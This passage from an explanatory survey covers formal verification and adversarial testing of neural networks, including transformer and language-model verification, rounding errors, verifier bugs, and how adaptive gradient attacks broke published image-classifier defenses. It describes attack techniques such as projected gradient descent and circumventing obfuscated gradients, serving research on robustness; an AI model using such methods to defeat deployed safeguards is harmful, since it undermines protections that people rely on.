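With this method, Athavale and colleagues verified networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons in a layer, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The best earlier method had reached 15 neurons. They report that tools for local robustness handle thousands. Verifying the whole input space instead of one ball therefore reduces the network size a verifier can handle by at least a factor of ten.

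### Transformers and language models

In the ReLU networks described so far, each layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and a verifier that works with linear bounds needs a linear bound for every such product. Suppose that q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Then q·k is at most q and also at most k, so either one can serve as an upper bound. The smaller of the two is a better bound, but it is not linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a ReLU to express it:

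min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k).

The verifier can now replace the ReLU with its lower line, α·(q − k), as it does for an ordinary neuron, which gives the bound (1 − α)·q + α·k. An earlier method always used q, which corresponds to α = 0 and overestimates the product by as much as 1, at q = 1 and k = 0. With α = 1/2 the largest error is 0.5, and the verifier can adjust α to suit the property being verified.

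Liu and colleagues tested the new bounds on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. These models represent each word by an embedding, a list of numbers. A property holds if the predicted sentiment stays the same when the embeddings of chosen words move by at most ε. The new bounds were more precise for most of the 1,400 properties, but took longer to compute.

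The safeNLP benchmark also concerns text, such as questions asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier analyzes only the small classifier that takes them as input. The input set is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a group of generated rewordings. A proof covers every point in the box, but another rewording of the same sentence may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

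In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models but proved a narrower kind of property. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. The main property is that a head still gives the most weight to the same word when all the embeddings move slightly. They examined two heads that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. On 60 sentences containing a repeated name, they proved the property at a radius of 0.0005 in every sentence for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. At a radius of 0.002, they could not prove it for either head.

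These radii are tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-word substitution. The ball therefore contains no other sentence, so the proof does not cover even one changed word.

They also report results for several layers and for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. There the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample, while a search for counterexamples suggested that the property might hold in up to 90.9%. These results depend on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They also prove a bound on this error, but it is much looser. The estimate may well be adequate in practice, but a result that relies on it isn't a formal certificate.

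To limit what a chatbot might write, a proof would have to cover sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), not just show that a sentiment label or an attention weight is stable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and about 6 × 10^18 of four. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier with no access to the model's internals may have to check every sequence.

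Agarwal and colleagues propose to translate the transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and numerical weights on the transitions between them, for which verification algorithms already exist. Attention computes a weighted average, so one can compute it token by token from two running totals, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. This step is exact, but they carry it out for only a single attention layer. Reducing the running totals to a finite number of states is an approximation. They then use random samples to test whether the automaton is close enough to the transformer, which gives a statistical certificate of the match. A proof about the automaton therefore doesn't automatically hold for the transformer.

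NeuralSAT's developers are also working on language models. Their paper *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, is about representing sets of values inside large GPT models so that a verifier can carry them from layer to layer.

Other types of language model may be easier to verify than transformers. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied models such as Mamba, which read a text one token at a time and store what they need in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new term. If the factor is 0.5 and the new term is uncertain by at most 0.1, the uncertainty of the state never exceeds 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, however long the text is.

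For other update rules, the intervals can grow without limit while the true values stay bounded. In one two-dimensional example, the true state shrinks by about 15% per step without new input, but the computed intervals eventually widen by 20% per step. Xie and Alanwar obtained certificates that hold for any number of repetitions of a slightly perturbed piece of context. These certificates cover small classifiers, some of which lost accuracy when trained to satisfy them.

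### What AI progress changes

AI is already improving the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines established techniques, such as adjustable linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound procedure for graphics processors. They think this procedure may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems. Bak's group also entered its older verifier, nnenum, which solved 1,378 but ran without a graphics processor.

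AI also writes proofs about ordinary software on a large scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Experts had previously spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that language models suit this work because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can make mistakes and try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a similar project in mathematics, in which a researcher had Claude work on turning Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof into a form that a computer can check.

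Proving a property of learned weights is different from proving that code is safe. When code is safe, a programmer could usually state the reason, for example that a loop checks each position before reading from it. A proof can follow that reason and cover inputs of every length in a few lines. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce errors on examples, and no one chooses each weight for a reason. A property may hold only because thousands of small contributions happen to add up to a positive score. In that case the known proofs are long lists of cases, like the 1.46 million leaves in Marabou's certificates for 113 aircraft properties.

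A more capable author can't always shorten such a proof. Because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, some true properties have no short proof in any proof system unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most computer scientists believe they aren't. AI might still shorten the proofs for particular networks by finding tighter bounds, better ways to split a problem, or a regularity in the weights that makes it unnecessary to check millions of cases.

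Networks are also harder to repair than code. If a bug makes a property of a program false, Claude can change a few lines and leave the rest alone. The usual repair for a network is to retrain it, which can change its behavior on every input. In the certified-training results, the CIFAR-10 network trained for a radius of 2/255 classifies 83.54% of images correctly, while the one trained for 8/255 classifies 57.19% correctly.

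Kleppmann's argument also requires a proof that a checker can examine. Tools in the competition must submit an input when they report a counterexample, but they need no proof to report that a property is true. Vibecheck made no known errors in 2026, but its users still have to trust the verifier, much of which an AI wrote. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

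## What a correct proof leaves open

A proof that a network meets its specification establishes a prediction's safety only if the specification describes safety, the proof applies to the program that actually runs, the verifier made no mistake, and a network that meets its specification makes the surrounding system safe. Researchers have published cases where each of these assumptions fails. Defenders of formal certificates have replies, some stronger than others.

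### The specification

Most proofs show that a label stays the same throughout a perturbation ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the radius of this ball is only a distance to inputs with a different label. Papers often describe it as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that somebody has manipulated to cause an error. But if the certified input has itself been manipulated, the nearest input with a different label may be the original, unmanipulated one.

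The three-neuron network assigns class B to (0.1, 0). Suppose that B is correct and that an attacker adds 0.5 to x1. The network now receives (0.6, 0) and assigns it class A. A verifier can prove that this classification is stable within a radius of 0.34, and the proof is valid even though the attack has succeeded.

In a more extreme example from Cullen and colleagues, a classifier gives the same answer to every input, so all its predictions are stable and most are wrong. They also think certificates could reduce security, because a company that believes its model is certified against attacks may neglect other defenses, and an attacker who can see the certificates can skip changes that are certified not to alter the label. So they want to restrict certificates to people with trusted access to the model. In their view, the only reliable information for a user is that a prediction has no certificate.

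Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already answered part of this objection in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* The ℓp distances are a family that includes L-infinity. Suppose that attackers can change an input by at most ε, and that the system answers only if it can prove that every input within ε of the one it received gets the same label. The original input is within ε, so it gets that label too. The system still can't detect whether an attack took place, but the proof shows that such an attack would not have changed the label. In the example above, the attacker moved the input by 0.5, more than the certified radius of 0.34, so this guarantee did not apply.

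Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for attackers who are known to stay within the limit. So it matters whether anything forces an attacker to do so. Someone who uploads an image file can change any pixel by any amount. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but may be far from the original in L-infinity distance.

Mangal and colleagues reply that stability in a ball is a minimum requirement, not a definition of safety. Nobody knows how to define "looks the same to a person" formally, and if a second network judged similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once. Some changes can be described by a few parameters, such as an angle of rotation, and a verifier can then use a ball of parameter values. Ladner and colleagues included a benchmark of this kind in the 2026 competition, with images from a robot's moving camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's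 100 problems, but the camera movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees.

Certified accuracy has a clearer meaning than a single certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove that it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius. If the network classifies an input correctly and a verifier has proved stability, no permitted change alters the network's label, so the prediction remains correct as long as the true class also stays the same throughout the ball. One CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255. If the true classes stay the same within that radius, no attack within it, including any not yet invented, can reduce the network's accuracy on those test images below that figure. Accuracy measured against a fixed set of attacks gives no such bound. For new images from the same source, the certified figure is subject to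 sampling error.

The assumption about the true class sometimes fails, and then the specification is too strict. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined 695 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for one MNIST network. In some of them the network's answer was defensible, such as "6" for a slightly altered 0 that looked like a 6. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers ran nine other classifiers on the counterexamples and counted the network's answer as reasonable if at least three of them agreed with it, which they did in 48 cases (6.9%). The researchers then checked the images by eye and overruled the nine classifiers in 57 cases, which brought the total to 79 (11%). They report 12.86%, which does not match their counts. For a CIFAR-10 network, the same procedure gives 35 of 615 counterexamples (6%).

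Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the specification to let the network give any label that the other classifiers accepted for the original image. For another MNIST network, this raised the number of proofs from 518 to 551 out of about 1,000 images, without any change to the network. However, the meaning of "safe" now depends on which labels nine other networks accept, and those networks may share the same mistakes.

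Proofs about balls also cover few of the inputs that a network will receive. Geng and colleagues reported in 2022 that, at the radii they used, balls around MNIST training images contained no test images. This fits the earlier example of a 1 whose nearest neighbor was farther away than a counterexample. Engineers therefore can't rely on ball proofs prepared in advance to cover new inputs. They need either a wider kind of specification, such as an activation pattern, or a new proof for each input at runtime. Mangal and colleagues favor runtime proofs combined with certified training, because fast methods can produce useful bounds for networks trained this way.

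### The deployed program

Verifiers usually prove properties of a function on real numbers, but the program in use rounds its results. Szász and colleagues argue that the program therefore computes a different function, which depends on the order of the additions. Their example is the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision. This number format has 53 significant bits, so just above 2^53 it can represent only even integers. If the program adds 1 first, the result is rounded down to 2^53, and the final answer is 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 0 and then the correct answer, 1.

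A neuron in a large network may add thousands of terms. The order of addition depends on the hardware and the software library, and on parallel processors it can vary from one run to the next. Even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, counting every way of pairing numbers and partial sums.

A verifier that handles its own rounding carefully can still be wrong about the deployed program. If it computes an interval for the sum above by subtracting first, it gets the interval from 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that a program adding in the other order would produce. Szász and colleagues prove that the standard bounding methods have this weakness. They also built networks that behave differently when deployed than in exact arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. Running the verifier in exact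 arithmetic would not have helped, because it would still have analyzed a different function from the one the deployed program computes.

Those networks were malicious by design, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had earlier found verification errors on networks that nobody had tampered with. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had reported that certain images had no counterexamples within the perturbation ball. The researchers found counterexamples there that standard implementations of the network misclassified. These counterexamples lay so close to the decision boundary that rounding determined their label.

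Requiring a margin can solve this problem in many ordinary cases. If the proof shows that the right class wins by more than the largest possible rounding error, rounding cannot change the label. Within 0.1 of (0.6, 0), the three-neuron network's score is at least 0.75. In single precision, which has 24 significant bits, rounding changes the score by about a millionth at most, so this proof also holds for the deployed program.

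*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. It bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer passes on the previous layer's errors, scaled by its weights, and adds its own error, which grows with the number and size of the terms. If the margin exceeds the final bound, the label is the same in every order of addition. Large intermediate values, such as the 2^53 above, make the bound large. A network whose label depended on rounding would therefore fail the test, and the verifier would return "undecided" instead of a wrong proof.

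They also show that no rounding happens if all the terms of a neuron's sum are integers whose absolute values add up to at most 2^24. Every partial sum is then an integer of at most that size, which single precision can store exactly, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The same argument works for multiples of a fixed fraction such as 1/8.

With these results and several proof methods, Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 small networks in single precision. A language model had written the networks' weights directly from a description of the task, such as checking the digits of a card number. Trained networks have less convenient weights and usually many more layers and neurons, so their error bounds may be too loose to be useful. The guarantees also no longer hold if the software switches to 16-bit numbers or uses certain fast convolution algorithms. For example, a network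 that computes distances in a maze is exact in single precision but goes wrong in a 16-bit format from 684 steps onward.

Another solution is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a multiple of the same small step, as amounts of money are multiples of a cent. Additions are exact in any order as long as the total stays within range, and the rounding error in multiplications has a known limit. Szász and colleagues point to this as a way to get proofs that hold in practice. Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks, which store numbers in such coarse formats, for the same reason.

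Engineers who keep floating-point arithmetic can instead include the deployment environment in what they verify: the number format, the rounding rule and every order of addition the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues consider this the right target but argue that such a proof is much harder to compute than one about real numbers. They knew of no verifier that was sound when the order of addition varied at random.

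### The verifier

Verifiers themselves have bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 incorrect results for Agate (an early version of a new tool), 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

Most of these incorrect results may not be false proofs. The published totals combine false proofs with cases in which a tool reported a violation but did not supply a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Of the 152 incorrect results from NeuralSAT and nnenum, 140 came from the safeNLP benchmark.

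The competition can also miss false proofs. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalize a tool for reporting "proved" only if somebody submits a valid counterexample. For example, the entry SobolBox evaluates the network at many points, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but SobolBox still earned points for 204 of them and received only two penalties in the regular track. Other tools proved many of the 204 properties, so those are true, but SobolBox had only failed to find a violation.

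Rounding also complicates judging. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organizers check the output on one fixed software version. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

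Testing verifiers properly requires problems with known answers, such as the networks built from 3-SAT formulas. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides another set, made of networks with planted counterexamples. These must be hard for attacks to find, because most verifiers first run a quick attack and start proving only if it finds nothing. If the attack found the planted input, the test would never reach the code that produces proofs. The networks were therefore trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else. The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks of various types, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

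The competition has included a version of this benchmark. In 2025, every problem in it had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any claimed proof as a likely sign of a bug. In 2026, it had 60 problems, and five tools each received credit for 14 proofs. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on it. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, had one, which was its only incorrect result.

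Passing these tests gives a verifier only an empirical certificate, because it may still have other bugs. A stronger response is to make the verifier produce, for each proof, evidence that a simple program can check. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes this evidence in detail. It consists of the multipliers introduced earlier, which combine the inequalities in each case of the search tree into a contradiction. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds up the results. If all the variables cancel and leave a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.03 for the ball of radius 0.34 around (0.6, 0), that case contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

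The checker works with exact fractions and rejects any bad list of multipliers, so it does not matter who wrote the verifier or whether it rounded its numbers while searching for the multipliers. Gokavarapu also proves that a case with d variables needs at most d + 1 inequalities with nonzero multipliers, which keeps the evidence for each case small. The number of cases can still be enormous, as in Marabou's certificates with more than a million leaves.

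Such a checker removes most of the need to trust the verifier, but someone still has to confirm that the inequalities describe the right network and specification, and that the cases together cover every possibility. The checker must also be correct, although it is short enough to inspect or even verify. Because it computes with exact fractions, the proof is about the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed program rounds, so the proof needs a margin for rounding error before it applies to that program.

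### The system around the network

A correct proof about a network may imply little about the system that uses it. For example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy the third property, because it would never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but the aircraft might fly almost straight on. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the whole series of advisories, because each one changes the course and therefore the network's next input.

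In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed this closed loop for the early networks that researchers had used as a test case for years. They worked backward from collisions, computing which earlier positions could lead to one if the aircraft followed the network's advice. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to the network. When this failed to prove safety, they refined the grid until they found collisions that also occurred without the rounding.

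The networks allowed collisions even under the favorable assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and maneuvered ideally, and the intruder flew in a straight line. This does not contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues, which concern individual advisories. The result applies to an early prototype, not to the collision-avoidance system that aircraft carry.

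Proofs about components may still contribute to the safety of a system. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vehicles and aircraft that steer by camera, in which more accurate image classifiers led to stronger system guarantees. Classifiers trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on inputs where their predictions were stable. Mangal and colleagues infer from these two observations that improving robustness can make the system safer. This argument is plausible, but it rests on a correlation and gives no guarantee for any particular system.

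A better reply is to verify the closed loop itself. Bak and Tran's analysis was formal and could have ended in a proof if the networks had been good enough. The 2026 competition included a closed-loop benchmark with a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The network to be verified combines the controller, a model of how the drone moves and a function similar to energy. If this function decreases at every step, the drone settles at its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

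This network has only six inputs and 275 parameters, far fewer than a system that steers by camera would need. The model of the drone's motion is also a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight. The proofs therefore apply only to a drone that moves exactly as this model predicts. To extend them to a real drone, engineers would have to bound how far its motion can differ from the model's predictions, including the effects of wind, worn motors and delayed sensor readings.

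## What a failed search for counterexamples shows

When nobody can prove that a network is robust, its developers can still search for counterexamples and report how often the search failed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that a failed search can mean either that the network is robust or that the search was too weak to find the counterexamples that exist.

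### Searching with gradients

Most searches use the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input coordinate would affect the network's error. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) outlines the most common method, projected gradient descent. In an L-infinity ball, the search starts at a random point and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. If a coordinate leaves the ball, the search resets it to the nearest permitted value. After a set number of these steps, it checks whether the network's label has changed.

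Suppose the search covers the ball of radius 0.36 around (0.6, 0) for the three-neuron network, starting at the center with steps of 0.1. Near this point the score is 3·x1 − 0.75, so lowering x1 lowers the score, while x2 has no effect. The search moves x1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A fourth full step would take x1 to 0.2, outside the ball, so the search stops at 0.24. The score there is −0.02, so this point is a counterexample.

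With only three steps, the search would have ended at 0.3 and missed the counterexample that exists. At radius 0.34, it ends at 0.26 with a score of 0.03 and finds nothing, however many steps it takes. The result is the same in both cases, although a verifier can prove that there is no counterexample at radius 0.34.

One counterexample refutes the claim that a label is stable throughout a ball, but no number of failed searches proves it, because another method might still succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) likewise note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. Claims based on published tests are usually weaker, such as 70% accuracy under attack. Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample cannot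 refute such a figure, since it already allows for failures. Refuting it requires a search that succeeds much more often than the original one.

### Between the attack and the proof

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have no counterexample in their perturbation ball. Attacks overestimate it because they miss some counterexamples, and verifiers underestimate it because they fail to prove some true properties. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training robust networks, states the result as a chain:

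certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) published both bounds for several networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first used adversarial training on a "teacher" network, which means they trained it on images altered by projected gradient descent. They then trained a "student" network to match the teacher's outputs during certified training. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four methods, for the attacks and α,β-CROWN for the proofs. Their figures for CIFAR-10 divide the test images as follows.

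| Network and radius | Wrong without any attack | Attack succeeded | Neither attack nor proof succeeded | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 2/255 | 20.79% | 10.82% | 3.31% | 65.08% |
| Student, 8/255 | 46.31% | 17.00% | 0.85% | 35.84% |
| Teacher, 2/255 | 11.33% | 16.26% | about 72% | about 0% |

At 2/255, the student's robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, a gap of 3.31 percentage points. At 8/255, the gap is less than one point. For these two networks, the attack gave a close estimate of the true robust accuracy.

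The teacher's accuracy under attack is 72.41%, four points higher than the student's. The teacher may well be more robust, but the proofs give almost no support for that. α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so Melis and colleagues put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. The student's training made it unusually easy to analyze, so the small gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy does not show that AutoAttack is equally thorough on the teacher.

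### Defenses that passed their own tests

When only the upper bound is available, any judgment of safety depends on the quality of the attack. Researchers learned this from several image classifier defenses that withstood their designers' attacks but failed soon afterward.

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them obfuscated gradients: they left the counterexamples in place but removed the information that a gradient-based search needs to find them. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

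For example, suppose a defense rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before the three-neuron network receives it. A tiny change to the input now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. The point (0.24, 0) is still a counterexample, because it rounds to (0.2, 0), where the score is −0.1. An attacker can find it by running the defended network unchanged but computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. The search then takes the same path as before.

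A similar defense among the seven replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, less than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Averaging the gradient over many random choices reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had dismissed an attack over many such choices as "computationally impossible". The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

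Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every new defense with an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses had undergone such a test in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They then examined 13 recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively by their own designers, and defeated all 13. They had chosen the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defenses fail in general, but it does show that a test described as adaptive can still be too weak.

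The designers had often reused an attack that worked against an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. In other cases the search optimized the wrong quantity, so even a perfect optimizer could have missed the counterexamples. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. But no single attack would have defeated all 13 defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They reached that conclusion in 2020, before AI agents could write a program like Vibecheck, and it may no longer be true.

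Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random guessing finds counterexamples that a gradient-based search misses, and another is that a larger perturbation ball does not make attacks more successful. They said the list might be incomplete, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that some defenses obfuscate gradients without showing the signs.

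### Standard benchmarks

Since designers tend to test their own defenses with attacks that are too weak, researchers now also rely on a standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every model and treats adaptive attacks as a complement. If an outside researcher finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard uses the lower accuracy. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, invites such attacks because designers could otherwise tune their defenses to resist AutoAttack alone.

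*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the leaderboard's 186 robust models, which date from 2018 to 2024. The best one on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The 98 models in that category average 53.44% under AutoAttack. On unaltered images, these models are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

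Melis and colleagues list 40.39% as the highest certified accuracy for the same dataset and radius, almost 35 points below the best result under attack. The two figures belong to different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same network's robust accuracy. Some of the difference may come from real robustness that no verifier can yet prove, and some may come from counterexamples that AutoAttack misses.

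An average can also hide inputs that are especially easy to attack. To look for such inputs, Jung and Szyller planted "canaries", mislabeled training images near a decision boundary. After adversarial training, they searched for a small change to each canary that would make the network predict its original label. With canaries making up 1% of the training data, the search succeeded for 91.10% of those whose wrong label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the canary search pushes an image toward its true class and the ordinary attack pushes it away. The experiment shows that a network can have very fragile predictions that have little effect on its average, but not how many arise naturally.

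### Neuron coverage

Attacks search for failures near particular inputs. Neuron coverage is instead meant to show whether a set of tests has exercised the whole network. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. A test cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs, so low code coverage is a useful warning. Code coverage means little for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same few lines of code and only the neurons' outputs differ. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed measuring the share of neurons that the test inputs activate. The 10,000 test images of MNIST activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the paper's three classifiers of handwritten digits.

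Aviation and other safety-critical industries use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which is based on the branches in a program. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) argues that this measure is useless for neural networks. A network built from smooth functions has no branches, so a single test satisfies the measure. In a ReLU network, every neuron is a branch, so the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

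Counting single neurons avoids that explosion but is easy to satisfy. In the three-neuron network, the input (0.6, 0) switches on all three neurons, so this one test reaches 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. It doesn't produce class B or reveal the counterexample at (0.24, 0). Later criteria are finer. One divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and others count combinations of neurons.

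Finer coverage criteria still do not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported counterexamples throughout the regions that such criteria define. It argued that the adversarial search used to generate the tests was a more likely reason they found errors than their high coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the connection on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard attacks to also reward activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. These results may arise partly because a search with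 two goals achieves each less well. They are therefore stronger evidence against using coverage as a target than against using it to describe a finished test suite, and Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against the first use.

More recent work has not solved the problems with neuron coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reviewed a leading 2023 criterion that measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. They found that its value can depend on the order of the tests and that adding a test can lower it, which violates the basic requirement of monotonicity.

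In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. The criteria did better at measuring variety. They correctly reflected how diverse the test inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how well the tests covered the different categories in 30. Coverage can reveal that a test suite is repetitive, but high coverage is not evidence that a network is safe.

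### When a failed search is strong evidence

A failed search deserves more trust if the same search finds planted failures. SoundnessBench applies this idea to verifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues apply it to attacks. They keep all of a network's layers except the last and train a new last layer to tell points well inside the perturbation ball from points on its surface. Every surface point then gets a different label from the center, which makes it a counterexample. To pass the test, the original attack has to find one. They also try random points as a control, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy.

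Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defenses, and the designers' own attacks failed it for 11 of them. Other researchers had already defeated nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues defeated the remaining two. An attack must pass the test for its failure to find counterexamples to be good evidence of safety, but passing is not sufficient, because the network's natural counterexamples may be harder to find than the ones planted for the test.

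If a system has a check that rejects suspicious inputs, a counterexample must get the wrong label and also pass the check. An attack that aims only at the label does not test the check, whether that check is a separate detector or a comparison with an activation pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues test whether an attack accounts for the detector by reversing the task, so that the attack must find an input that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail this test. If the designers later change the check, they need a new attack, because the old one was adapted to the earlier system.

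The report of a search should state the permitted perturbation, the attacker's access to the network, and the number of steps and restarts. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the search needed to converge. They reject claims that depend on limiting the attacker's computing time, because making each search ten times slower doesn't remove any counterexamples.

They also recommend counting an input as robust only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of the images, reporting only one attack gives an accuracy of 70%, when the true figure is at most 40%. Removing the limit on the perturbation also tests the search itself. An attack can then turn any image into one of another class, so if it still fails on some images, the search is at fault.

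## Activation patterns that have been proved

An activation pattern used as a formal certificate must be strict enough for a proof to succeed but loose enough for many inputs to match it.

In the three-neuron network, the pattern (on, on, either) is too loose for class A, while (on, on, on) is proved but stricter than necessary. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so whatever states h1 and h2 are in,

h1 + h2 ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1.

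Whenever h3 is on, the score is therefore at least 2·x1 + (x1 − 0.25) − 0.5 = 3·x1 − 0.75. This bound is positive because h3 is on only if x1 is greater than 0.25. This proves the looser pattern (either, either, on).

Loosening the pattern increases its coverage, the share of the class's inputs that follow it. If all inputs in the square are equally likely, (on, on, on) covers 45% of the inputs that the network assigns to class A, and (either, either, on) covers 73%.

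### Learning patterns with decision trees

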